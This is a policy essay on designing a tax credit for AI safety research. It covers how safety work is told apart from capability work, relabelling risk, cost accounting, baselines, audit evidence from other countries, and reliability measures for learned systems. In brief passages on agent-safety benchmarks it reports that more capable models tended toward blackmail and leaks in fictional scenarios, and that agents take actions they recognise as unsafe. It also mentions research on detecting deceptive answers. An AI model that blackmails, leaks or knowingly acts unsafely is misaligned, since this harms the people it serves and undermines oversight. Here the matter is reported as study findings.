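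Ren and colleagues also describe how capability work comes to be labeled as safety work. Companies want to look responsible, researchers adjust their applications to please grant-makers, and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. This assumption matters for a tax credit because the easiest way to administer one would be to count the salaries of everyone in a department called "safety".

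Work on a capability-linked property can still be valuable. A hospital is better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. The better argument for excluding such work from a subsidy is that developers will do it anyway, so its additionality is probably low. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that if a property improves as models grow, researchers' time is better spent on problems that growth won't solve.

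The correlations also describe benchmarks across many models rather than individual projects. A team could improve a model's truthfulness without changing its other abilities, which would be a real safety gain even on a benchmark that usually tracks capability. The natural check is to compare the same model before and after the work. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have stopped following this kind of rule before, because it is easier to raise a popular score by using a stronger model.

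### What newer tests have found

The 2024 study used models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are long out of date, and most of its tests involved answering questions. Research from 2026 has looked more at agents, where the link between safety and capability seems weaker. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured each model's general knowledge with two standard exams. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but only 0.08 with resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave somewhat worse.

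*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, reports similar results for some more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more inclined to misbehave on their own. It also finds that agents repeatedly recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. This fits the 2024 results, where knowledge of ethics tracked capability but good behaviour did not.

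*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. They don't claim to know why, but developers' choices probably played some part. These findings are encouraging for anyone designing a subsidy, because they suggest that some safety work is distinct from making models stronger, at least for agents.

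The same research shows why it is risky to write a correlation threshold into law. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was close to zero (0.02). The correlation between one safety measure and general knowledge fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20, and the negative correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when they extended the sample to 40. If a statute accepted only benchmarks with a correlation below 0.4, a benchmark might qualify one year and not the next because someone had added a dozen models to the sample.

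The choice of score also matters. One of the four benchmarks asks models to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's headline measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results. So this evidence is useful to experts deciding what belongs on a list, but a tax inspector shouldn't have to apply it as a formula.

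### Training from human feedback

The overlap is clearest in the method developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the main model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

Training a model on people's choices between responses makes it safer when they are choosing between a refusal and a recipe for nerve gas, and makes it a better product when they are choosing between two summaries of a sales report. Both sets of comparisons can go into the same training run, with the same staff and computers. A company could truthfully describe all of this work as alignment with human values, the second of the eight listed areas.

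The main reason for scepticism, given by Ren and colleagues, is that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them largely means training it to be smarter. Their two benchmarks of human preference correlated with capability at 78.7 and 62.1 per cent. They also found that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, so turning a base model into a chat model may even worsen calibration, which is a safety property.

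Still, excluding feedback training altogether would rule out some of the most practical safety work. Dividing it by content makes more sense, and the "shrinking-back rule" in section 41 offers a way to do this. If a product as a whole fails the research tests, the inspector applies them to its most significant part, and then to smaller parts, until something passes or nothing is left. In the eCFR's example, modifications to a motorcycle engine may fail while the new carburettor inside it passes. A safety scheme could treat a training run in the same way. The whole run would fail the safety condition, but the comparisons about dangerous requests, and the work of designing them, could pass. The rules on qualifying spending would then need to cover how to divide the shared computing bill.

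Section 41's 80 per cent rule is less suitable to copy. Once 80 per cent of the research on a component is experimentation, the remaining 20 per cent can usually count too. If a safety credit used the same rule, a $10 million project with $8 million of refusal training and $2 million of general polish would qualify in full. At a credit rate of 25 per cent, the public would pay $500,000 towards the polish.

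### Does a loose definition matter?

Some supporters of incentives think the boundary problem is less serious than it looks. Arbel argues that diverting a modest subsidy to capabilities work would be irrational, partly because developers already have about as much reason to invest in capabilities as they could have, and partly because they would risk their reputation. The companion paper with Eyal-Cohen adds attestations and audits.

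This argument is convincing about diversion. An extra $10 million obtained under false pretences won't noticeably improve the models of a company already spending billions on them. Relabelling is the more serious risk because it doesn't require diverting any money.

Haykel's illustration makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. An imaginary developer has $40 million of qualifying research and receives a benefit of $10 million. Suppose that it relabels another $40 million of ordinary feedback training as alignment research, that the paperwork costs $500,000, and that if the IRS notices, the company must repay the extra $10 million with a 20 per cent penalty. If p is the chance of detection, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

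10(1 − p) − 2p − 0.5

which is positive unless p is above 79 per cent. Very few audits are that thorough. The paperwork, moreover, is a service that companies can already buy for the ordinary research credit. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026), two tax specialists from KPMG suggest that companies using AI to write software could treat bugs as failed experiments. A record headed "Bug: Page crashes" might become "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock". They may well be right that some of this debugging is real experimentation, and they note that no official guidance exists yet. But it shows how little scheming a new description requires.

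Reputation offers only partial protection against mislabeled safety work, because people can mislabel work sincerely, in which case there is no scandal to fear. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported scores on a version of a bias test as evidence of safety, although that version mostly measures question-answering and the test's creators had included it only for contrast. They call this a mistake rather than a deception. A duty to publish the research would help more, since outsiders could then read the work a company had claimed as safety.

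Relabelling would also defeat the credit's purpose, which is to direct new spending toward safety work. If a research director can earn the same credit by renaming an existing team, the credit gives them no reason to assign the next team to safety.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's second reply is to start with broad but verifiable categories and refine them. Narotzki's review of the 2025 draft mentions four kinds of spending: training staff in secure design, alignment research, testing against hostile attacks, and interpretability. But it is hard to make a category both broad and verifiable. Staff training is easy to verify from invoices and attendance records, but a course may have little effect on safety. Alignment research matters more, but as the example of human feedback shows, an inspector can verify that a company spent the money without being able to tell whether it was for safety.

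Any list of eligible work drawn up today will surely need refining. Ren and colleagues found that some older tests of robustness, built from tricky sentences and images, may once have measured something distinct but now track general ability. It is less clear that the first list should be broad. Removing a category later would be harder than adding one, because companies will fight to keep a credit they already receive, while nobody loses from an addition. A short list does draw staff away from useful work that isn't on it, but the government can reduce this problem by letting companies apply for credit for unlisted projects. If a broad list led the government to pay for ordinary product development for several years, that would be harder to recover from.

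### Six projects under the four approaches

The differences between the approaches are easiest to see with particular projects. Suppose that one developer submits six claims:

- Interpretability: a search for signals inside a model that appear just before it gives a deceptive answer
- Refusal training: a new way to make a model refuse disguised requests for help with nerve agents
- Hallucination reduction: work to stop a legal assistant from inventing court cases
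- Weight security: a new hardware lock to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour
- Routine testing: running an established set of safety tests before each release
- Faster reward model: halving the computing cost of the reward model used in all feedback training

The verdicts below are judgements, and a lawyer could contest several of them. The table lists the eight areas from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The effect column records whether there is evidence of lower risk beyond what general improvement would bring, and the last column is based on criteria like those of the grant programmes.

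| Project | List of subjects | Stated purpose | Effect on risk | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes, as transparency | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Refusal training | Yes, as security or alignment | Yes | Yes, if it withstands new attacks | Probably |
| Hallucination reduction | Arguable, as robustness | Yes, if worded as preventing harm | Doubtful | Experts may split |
| Weight security | Yes, as security | Yes | Likely, but hard to measure | Depends on the panel's remit |
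| Routine testing | Probably not | Yes | Only if it changes a release | No |
| Faster reward model | Arguable, as alignment | Yes, if worded as alignment | No | Probably not |

If each project cost $4 million and the credit were 25 per cent, the company could claim $6 million by stating the right purposes. Under a strict test of effect, it might get only $1 million, for the refusal training. The approaches more or less agree only on that project, and even there the method has to be new, because repeating last year's refusal training on this year's model would be unlikely to qualify as research.

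Interpretability could turn out to be the most valuable of the six, but nobody will know for years, which is the problem with paying only for effects. Routine testing might prevent more harm this year than any of the others, and its purpose is clearly safety. But section 41 and the Frascati Manual both exclude it because the company isn't trying to learn anything new about how to build or test a model. A government that wants more routine testing should reward it as a practice and leave the research definition unchanged.

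The weight security project would fit the list well, but a panel of experts might rate it poorly. The Alignment Project, for example, funds work on risks from misaligned AI systems, while this project protects against human thieves. A panel therefore needs a written remit, which brings back part of the list. Section 41 could be another obstacle for the security project, because software for a company's own administrative and support functions must pass an extra test of innovation, and an inspector might put a security tool in that category.

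The last two disputes are about capability. Fewer invented court cases would protect clients, but the legal assistant's customers will pay for that without state support. The claim would be stronger if the team were working on whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know, since calibration error did not track capability in the 2024 study. The faster reward model makes all feedback training cheaper, including training a model to write better sales reports. It could also let a small safety team run more experiments, but that doesn't make it safety work, since a faster computer would do the same.

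### A draft definition

No single approach handles all six projects well, but each covers a weakness in another. A workable definition could combine them by requiring a project to meet five conditions:

1. It is research. It passes section 41's tests of technology and experimentation, or the five Frascati criteria if the scheme is to include social science. The company need not have a product in mind, and research prompted by a failure after release counts.
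2. It falls under a short list of subjects, each with examples of work that is in and work that is out. An entry for alignment would include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and exclude training it to give generally preferred answers.
3. A statement dated before the work began names the harm that the company wants to reduce and the evidence that would show progress. An improvement in general ability doesn't count as evidence. The project can still qualify if it fails.
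4. Where a project serves both safety and capability, only the part that meets the other conditions counts, however small, and there is no 80 per cent rule to carry the rest.
5. The name of the team, the title of the project and the company's own description settle nothing. The IRS already tells its examiners that "taxpayer labels are not controlling".

If a project's eligibility is still unclear, or the project fits nowhere on the list, the company could ask a panel of experts for a ruling before spending the money. The panel would publish its reasons, with secrets removed, so that other companies could rely on them and officials could see where the list needs changing. Because the panel would hear only difficult cases, it could take two months over each without delaying other companies' tax returns.

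The interpretability, refusal training and weight security projects would qualify under this definition. Routine testing would fail the first condition, and the faster reward model would fail the second. The panel would review the legal assistant project and might reasonably accept the work on admitting uncertainty and reject the rest.

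## Counting the spending that qualifies

Once officials accept that a project is safety work, someone has to calculate how much of its spending qualifies. The existing American research credit has rules for this, and a safety credit would probably borrow them. Congress designed those rules in the 1980s for ordinary laboratories, and they fit AI companies badly in several areas, especially computing.

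### Which costs count

Section 41 covers wages, supplies, rented computers and part of the price of contracted research. It excludes overhead, buildings and equipment that the company owns.

**Staff time.** The IRS guide counts the wages of people who do the research, supervise it directly or support it directly. An engineer running experiments on deceptive models would qualify, and so would the engineer's immediate manager and the technician who prepares the test data. A director two levels up usually would not, nor would the payroll clerk. The company multiplies each person's wages by the share of working hours they spent on qualifying work, but if that share reaches 80 per cent, all of the wages count. A researcher who earns $500,000 and spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on safety adds $375,000 to the qualifying spending. At 32 hours, the share reaches 80 per cent and the full $500,000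 counts. A safety credit should drop the 80 per cent rule and count the actual hours.

Wages also include bonuses and share options. The IRS looks at what the employee was doing in the year the company granted the options, but counts the gain in the year the employee exercises them. An AI company whose shares had risen tenfold could therefore report a large increase in safety spending in a year when its safety team did no more work than before. Counting options at their value when granted would avoid this.

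**Computing.** Payments to use someone else's computers count, but depreciable property (assets whose cost a company writes off over several years) does not. A developer that rents $10 million of cloud capacity for safety experiments can claim all of it, while one that runs the same experiments on its own chips can claim nothing for them. Since there is no safety reason for this difference, a scheme could allow a standard hourly charge for owned chips, capped at the market price of renting them.

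**Shared infrastructure.** Most safety teams share computers with the rest of the company, so the company needs to tag each job with a project code when it starts. A single training run that serves both safety and capability is harder to count. Suppose a run costs $10 million and 8 per cent of its processing time goes on examples about dangerous requests. A proportional rule would count $800,000. An incremental rule would count only what the company would have saved by leaving those examples out, which might be $300,000 if much of the cost was fixed. The incremental figure is closer to what the safety work cost, but nobody can observe it. The proportional rule is probably the better default because an inspector can check it against the logs.

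Under Section 41, only 65 per cent of a payment to an outside researcher counts towards the credit, though the US Treasury puts the share at 75 per cent for payments to qualifying research consortia. The company must sign the agreement before the work starts, have a right to the results and pay even if the research fails. At a 25 per cent credit rate, $1 million of in-house work earns $250,000, while $1 million paid to an independent laboratory earns $162,500. This seems backwards for safety research, where outsiders' findings are often more credible. Section 41 also excludes work done abroad. In an example from the regulation in eCFR, a company has to divide a scientist's wages between a laboratory in the United States and a test station in Antarctica. An American developer with a safety team in London would likewise have to exclude wages for work done there.

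**Records.** IRS examiners use payroll records, job descriptions, performance reviews and calendars to establish what each employee did, and the guide warns them not to rely on job titles. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that companies and the IRS often disagree about what evidence is enough, especially when the law changes years after a company recorded its expenses. These disputes weaken the incentive even when the company wins, according to GAO's *The Research Tax Credit's Design and Administration Can Be Improved* (2009), because a company that is unsure of its credit has less reason to do the research. The obvious remedy is for companies to keep weekly timesheets with project codes, computing logs, and the dated statement of purpose from the draft definition above, all made at the time of the work. The tax specialists writing for Bloomberg Government also suggest recording which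 designs a team rejected and why, since those details would be harder to invent three years later than a new project title.

### A credit is not an exemption

Matrix, the imaginary developer in Haykel's illustration, has $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel describes the $10 million that the 25 per cent rate produces both as the result of a tax credit and as "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. These benefits are very different, because a credit would reduce Matrix's tax by the full $10 million, while an exemption would save only the tax on $10 million of income.

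At the 21 per cent federal corporate rate, Matrix owes $210 million before any relief. A $10 million credit cuts that to $200 million. Exempting $10 million of income leaves $990 million to tax, so the bill is $207.9 million and Matrix saves only $2.1 million. The exemption covers about 5 per cent of the safety spending, compared with 25 per cent for the credit. To save Matrix $10 million, an exemption would have to cover $47.6 million of income, which is more than the company spent on safety.

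The original Americans for Responsible Innovation memo describes a 25 per cent credit, so the group presumably wants that rate, and a bill would need to specify it. The bill would also need to specify how the credit interacts with other tax rules. GAO's *Review of Studies of the Effectiveness of the Research Tax Credit* (1996) explains that, from 1989, companies had to reduce their deductions for research by the full amount of their research credit. If a safety credit copied that rule, Matrix would lose $10 million of deductions and pay $2.1 million more tax, leaving a net benefit of $7.9 million. However, the credit should complement existing research incentives, according to the memo, so Matrix might also claim the general research credit on the same $40 million.

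### Paying for the total or for the increase

Suppose Matrix spent $39 million on safety the year before. The plan requires spending to exceed the previous year's baseline, but it doesn't clearly say whether the credit applies to all the spending or only to the increase. Haykel's example applies it to all the spending, which gives a credit of $10 million. A credit on only the increase would be 25 per cent of $1 million, or $250,000.

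If Matrix would have spent the $39 million anyway, $9.75 million of the larger credit is a windfall. The public then pays $10 for each extra dollar of safety work, compared with 25 cents under a credit on the increase. Even the extra $1 million may not be due to the credit, since Matrix might have planned it already.

The general research credit has always been incremental because only the credit on extra spending can change a company's decision. In GAO's example, a company would spend $1,000 on research regardless and spends another $100 because of a 20 per cent credit. A credit on the full $1,100 costs the government $220, while a credit on the increase costs $20 and gives the company the same reason to spend the extra $100.

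But that only works if the baseline is right, and last year's spending is a poor baseline. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar and cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. If c is the credit rate and r is the rate at which the company discounts future money, its gain from the extra dollar is

c − c/(1 + r)

With r at 10 per cent, that is 2.3 cents. (This assumes that the company exceeds its baseline in both years.)

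The United States made a version of this mistake with its original 1981 research credit, which paid 25 per cent of spending above the average of the previous three years. GAO estimated that the credit was worth only 3 to 5 cents to companies per extra dollar of research spending, and that between 1981 and 1985 it stimulated 15 to 36 cents of research for each dollar of lost tax revenue. Four of the eight later studies that GAO reviewed supported an estimate of at least a dollar of research per dollar of credit, but GAO thought their data and methods left too much uncertainty to settle the question.

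In 1989 Congress tied the baseline to each company's ratio of research to sales in 1984–88. This stopped penalising growth, but the ratio gradually went out of date. By 2005 some companies were getting no credit for additional research while others got up to 13 per cent, and GAO concluded that a substantial portion of the money was a windfall. Companies can now choose a simpler option, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* describes as 14 per cent of spending above half the average of the previous three years. Under that option, a company with flat research spending still gets a credit on half of it.

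A baseline also gives companies a reason to hold spending down before the scheme starts. Suppose Matrix had planned to spend $39 million and then $40 million. If it delayed $1 million of work, it would report $38 million and then $41 million. The increase would triple, and a credit on the increase would rise from $250,000 to $750,000. A credit on the total would rise only from $10 million to $10.25 million.

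The total credit has a different problem, a cliff at the baseline. If Matrix had planned to spend $39 million in both years, it would get nothing, but delaying one dollar of spending from the first year to the second would earn it about $9.75 million. After that, its best strategy might be to raise safety spending by a token amount each year, since a big increase would make the next year's test harder to pass.

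Matrix could also get the same effect by describing $5 million of ordinary work as safety work in the second year only. Its increase would then go from $1 million to $6 million, and the incremental credit would be six times larger. The scheme should therefore make companies apply the same definitions to the baseline year, and inspectors should check that year just as carefully.

In a fast-growing industry, last year's spending may greatly underestimate what a company would spend without an incentive. If Matrix doubled its whole research budget from $1 billion to $2 billion, its safety spending might double to $78 million without any incentive, and a credit on the increase would pay Matrix $9.75 million without adding any safety spending. A better baseline might be the share of the research budget that went to safety in the three years before the government announced the scheme, multiplied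 by the current research budget. Matrix's share was 3.9 per cent, so its baseline would rise to $78 million and it would earn a credit only by giving safety a larger share. This resembles the 1989 reform and would become outdated in the same way, so Congress would have to reset it from time to time. Each reset would again give companies some reason to hold spending down.

| What the 25% credit covers | Matrix's credit | Value of an extra dollar | Main weakness |
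|---|---|---|---|
| All spending, if above last year's | $10 million | 25 cents above the line | Mostly windfall, with a cliff at the baseline |
| Increase over last year | $250,000 | About 2 cents after next year's loss | Penalises growth |
| Increase over a fixed $39 million | $250,000 | 25 cents | Goes out of date quickly |
| Increase over the earlier share of research spending | $250,000 if the research budget is flat | About 24 cents | Needs periodic resetting |

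### Evidence from other research incentives

No country has run a tax credit for AI safety research, so the evidence must come from other schemes. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of relabelling. It examines China's InnoCom programme, which cuts a company's income tax rate to 15 per cent if its R&D spending exceeds a set share of sales. The standard rate has been 25 per cent since 2008. From 2008 the thresholds were 6 per cent for small companies, 4 per cent for medium ones and 3 per cent for large ones.

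The researchers used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not above the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had little reason to join before the 2008 reform, began to cluster only afterwards. Reported R&D among large companies near the threshold was about 25 per cent higher in 2011 than it would have been without the programme.

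Some of that was relabelling. Chinese accounts record R&D as a type of administrative expense, so a company that renames office costs as research should show a fall in its other administrative expenses. Among large companies, these expenses dropped at the threshold by 0.8 per cent of sales, equal to about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Since companies choose whether to take part, the drop alone doesn't prove relabelling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company chooses between real research and relabelling, and fitted it to the data for large companies. They estimated from it that 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was relabelled on average, from about 4 per cent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42 per cent at the ninetieth. Real research also rose, by 16.4 per cent at the median company that responded.

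The 24 per cent figure could easily be too low for AI safety. The Chinese companies had to pass off administrative spending as research, but an AI developer would only have to pass off one kind of research as another. The same people would do both kinds on the same computers, so an inspector would not see a drop in a separate expense account.

Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common, because officials can concentrate their checks on fewer companies. Officials could do the same for frontier AI, since only a small number of companies develop frontier models. But the finding doesn't justify the threshold in the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan. A Chinese company had to raise its spending to a fixed share of sales, which could mean a large increase, while Matrix would only have to spend a dollar more than it did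 the previous year.

Britain has better evidence on how often claims break the rules. The tax authority, HMRC, investigates a random sample of claims for research tax relief, so its estimates don't depend on which companies look suspicious. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts error and fraud at 6.4 per cent of the cost of the relief in 2023–24, or £493 million, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 11.1 per cent. Its figure for 2025–26, 5.3 per cent (£475 million), is a projection from the earlier investigations. For small and medium-sized companies, officials had completed 334 of 350 sampled investigations and found that 109 claims, about a third, included some spending that didn't qualify. The sample deliberately included more high-value claims, so that proportion may not hold for all claims.

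The rate was much higher a few years earlier, at 17.6 per cent, or £1.34 billion, in 2021–22, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC attributes the improvement to changes such as compulsory digital claims, a form describing each project and more compliance staff. The rate is still high enough that the auditors qualified their opinion on the 2025–26 accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* (2026).

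For large businesses the 2023–24 estimate was only 1.3 per cent, based on 106 desk reviews by specialists. That low rate may not carry over to an AI scheme, even though its claimants would mostly be large. The British reviewers were checking whether work was R&D, and most of what a leading AI developer's research staff do would pass that test. They didn't have to decide whether it was *safety* R&D, which is the difficult part. The figures also measure compliance rather than additionality, so a claim for research the company would have done anyway doesn't count as an error.

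The main question about the Orphan Drug credit, the precedent that advocates of AI safety incentives like best, is whether it led to drug development that would not have happened anyway. The credit originally covered 50 per cent of the cost of clinical testing for rare-disease drugs, and Congress cut it to 25 per cent in 2017. A study described in Global Genes' *New White Paper from BIO, NORD, and EY Finds Orphan Drug Tax* (2015) claims that companies would have developed a third fewer new orphan drugs over 30 years without the credit, but its sponsors included the biotechnology industry's trade association, which had an obvious interest in that result. A more independent student thesis, Yang's *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (2022), found that the 2017 cut was associated with fewer drug candidates in development. It used a difference-in-differences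 method, which compares changes over time in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group.

The credit probably encouraged some research, but it is hard to say how much, because the 1983 law also gave companies seven years of protection from competing versions of a drug. Some of the money has surely gone to drugs that would have been profitable without it. Law professor Sean Tu found that orphan drugs earn companies almost as much as mainstream ones, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Research shows how much pharmaceutical companies are capitalizing on rare drug incentives* (2023), though this is partly because of the protection from competition.

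Companies have also found ways around the definition. A disease normally qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. RAPS's *FDA analyst counters critiques of Orphan Drug Act* describes critics' charge of "salami-slicing", in which a company wins approval for one drug in several subtypes of a disease. Bostyn's (2021) *Tackling Salami Slicing and Indication Stacking in Orphan Drug Innovation Incentives* discusses the same problem in the European Union, where the main reward is ten years of market protection. Defenders of the American law dispute how serious the abuse is, and some subtypes do need separate trials.

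An AI safety credit would be easier to exploit by slicing than the orphan drug credit, because outsiders can check how many patients have a disease and a drug regulator has to agree that the disease qualifies. The draft definition in the previous section lets a company claim the safety part of a mixed project, however small. This is fair, but it encourages companies to divide up their training runs in whatever way makes the safety part largest. Requiring the parts to add up to the project's actual cost, with no cost counted twice, would limit this problem. The orphan drug credit is also a weaker precedent for measuring results, because there is no count of successful safety research comparable to the public count of approved drugs for rare diseases.

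### Checking the claims

Resolving a dispute costs least before the company spends the money. Britain offers advance rulings on research claims, but few companies have used them. Only small and medium-sized companies claiming for the first time could apply, and respondents to a consultation complained of slow processing and inconsistent feedback. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) adds that some thought applying would invite scrutiny. A 12-month pilot that began in May 2026 is open to any eligible small or medium-sized company, and HMRC aims to answer within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026).

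Advance rulings should suit AI safety better, because there would be few claimants and their projects would be large, and because big companies told HMRC that early rulings help them plan. A ruling can settle whether a proposed project qualifies, but it can't confirm that the company later did the project or that it cost what the company says.

Whoever gives the ruling has to understand the work. Respondents to the British consultation repeatedly said that caseworkers lacked industry expertise. HMRC has set up a panel of six independent experts, in fields including AI, but they advise on guidance and don't assess individual claims. For a safety credit, technical reviewers would need to read the claims themselves, since general guidance can't separate a safety experiment from a capability experiment that uses the same code. These reviewers would need to be well paid and have no stake in the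 claimant or its rivals.

The Americans for Responsible Innovation plan requires publication, which brings in many more reviewers at little public cost. But a paper doesn't show how much a team spent, so a company could support a $4 million claim with a paper that cost $200,000. Publishing the amount claimed beside each paper would let other researchers notice implausible claims. This wouldn't work for research that is too dangerous to publish, so officials would have to audit those claims more closely.

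Sampling is the best check on the amounts. Because there are so few claimants, the inspector should audit every company and sample within each claim. The IRS guide suggests statistical sampling where a company claims the wages of too many employees to check individually. Suppose Matrix's $40 million was all for computing jobs of similar cost, and a reviewer examined 100 of them at random and found that 12 had nothing to do with safety. The best estimate is that $4.8 million of the claim is wrong, which would reduce a credit on the total by $1.2 million. But the margin of error is wide, and the wrong share could be roughly 6 to 18 per cent of the claim, so for sums this large it would be worth examining several hundred jobs.

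Clawback, which means recovering the credit after an audit finds a false claim, depends on the other checks. In the relabelling example in the previous section, the break-even chance of detection was 79 per cent. If the penalty equalled the credit instead of a fifth of it, that chance would fall to about 48 per cent, and if it were three times the credit, to about 24 per cent. Penalties that large would be unfair where a company and a reviewer honestly disagree about what counts as safety, and they might frighten careful companies away from the scheme. In those cases it would make more sense to recover the credit with interest, and to keep the heavy penalties for companies that invent or alter records. For loss-making developers that receive the credit in cash, the government could hold back part of the payment until the audit is complete, because it may be unable to recover money from a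 company that has gone bankrupt.

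## Why engineering reliability is hard to apply to learned systems

A buyer's credit avoids most of these accounting problems, but it needs a measure of reliability. Engineers developed one decades ago for machines and ordinary software. It is much harder to apply to a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

### The classical measure

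Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure over a stated time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to AI by counting future tasks instead of hours.

The simplest calculation assumes a constant failure rate, λ, so that a system is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. The probability that it runs for a time t without failing is

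R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time between failures is 1/λ. If λ is 0.01 per hour, the mean time between failures is 100 hours. This doesn't mean that the system will usually run for 100 hours. The chance of that is only 37 per cent, and even the chance of getting through a single day is 79 per cent.

Ordinary software doesn't wear out, and a given program always fails on the same inputs. Chance comes into it because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how this leads to the same formula. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure by time t is

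1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−pKt)

so λ is simply pK. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 and handles 100 inputs an hour has a λ of 0.01.

Hours are a poor unit for a system that sits idle until someone needs it, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Engineers then use the probability of failure on demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula that amounts to

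P = Σ Q(x)·F(x)

Q(x) is the share of demands of type x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. For a chatbot that may answer the same question differently each time, F(x) is instead the probability that it fails on x. The chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − P)^n, so an assistant that succeeds at 99 per cent of tasks has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 of them without a failure.

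The shares Q(x) make up the operational profile, and they matter more than the number of faults. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many failures as removing 100 of those rare faults, which prevents one failure every 50 years. For the same reason, the number of weaknesses that testers find in an AI model does not measure its reliability.

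These formulas require an agreed definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and a system that does not change between testing and use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sets out similar conditions for any reliability claim about AI.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

A pump that stops has clearly failed, but it is less clear whether an AI system has failed when its answer is accurate but rude, when its answer is correct but comes too late in a long conversation to be useful, or when it refuses to answer. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that sorted models' answers into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. These models are more reliable than their predecessors if avoiding a question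 counts as a failure, but they may be less reliable if only wrong answers count.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of reliability. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and count it as a success when a system reports that it cannot support a conclusion. A draft outline for an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), states that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates to AI using data on the status of services such as OpenAI's. Such data can reveal outages, but not bad advice given while a service is running. An AI legal assistant that invents court cases might therefore be unreliable by Pan and colleagues' standard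 but acceptable by the other two.

Even with an agreed definition, somebody has to apply it to each answer. Human judges disagree, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. Suppose a judge overlooks a share m of real failures and wrongly marks a share f of good answers as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a judge misses 10 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct answers. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks then has a measured failure rate of 1.09 per cent, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a measured rate of 1.01 per cent. The second system fails a tenth as often, but its measured rate is only 0.08 percentage points lower. Having experts recheck every flagged answer would remove most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the failures the judge missed. To estimate those, experts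 also have to check a sample of the answers that passed. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, since they may all share the same bias.

### Stating the operating conditions

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. This is manageable for a reactor's shutdown system, because engineers can describe the situations in which it has to act. Developers of a general-purpose AI model can't do the same, because one customer may use it to summarise leases and another to plan chemotherapy appointments, and others will find uses that the developer never considered.

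The mix of tasks can greatly change a model's success rate. Zhao reports that in experiments by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A customer with nine-tenths of its work like the first test and the rest like the second would get a success rate of about 87 per cent. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 59 per cent. If a buyer's credit relied on a single figure for the model, that figure could not be accurate for both customers.

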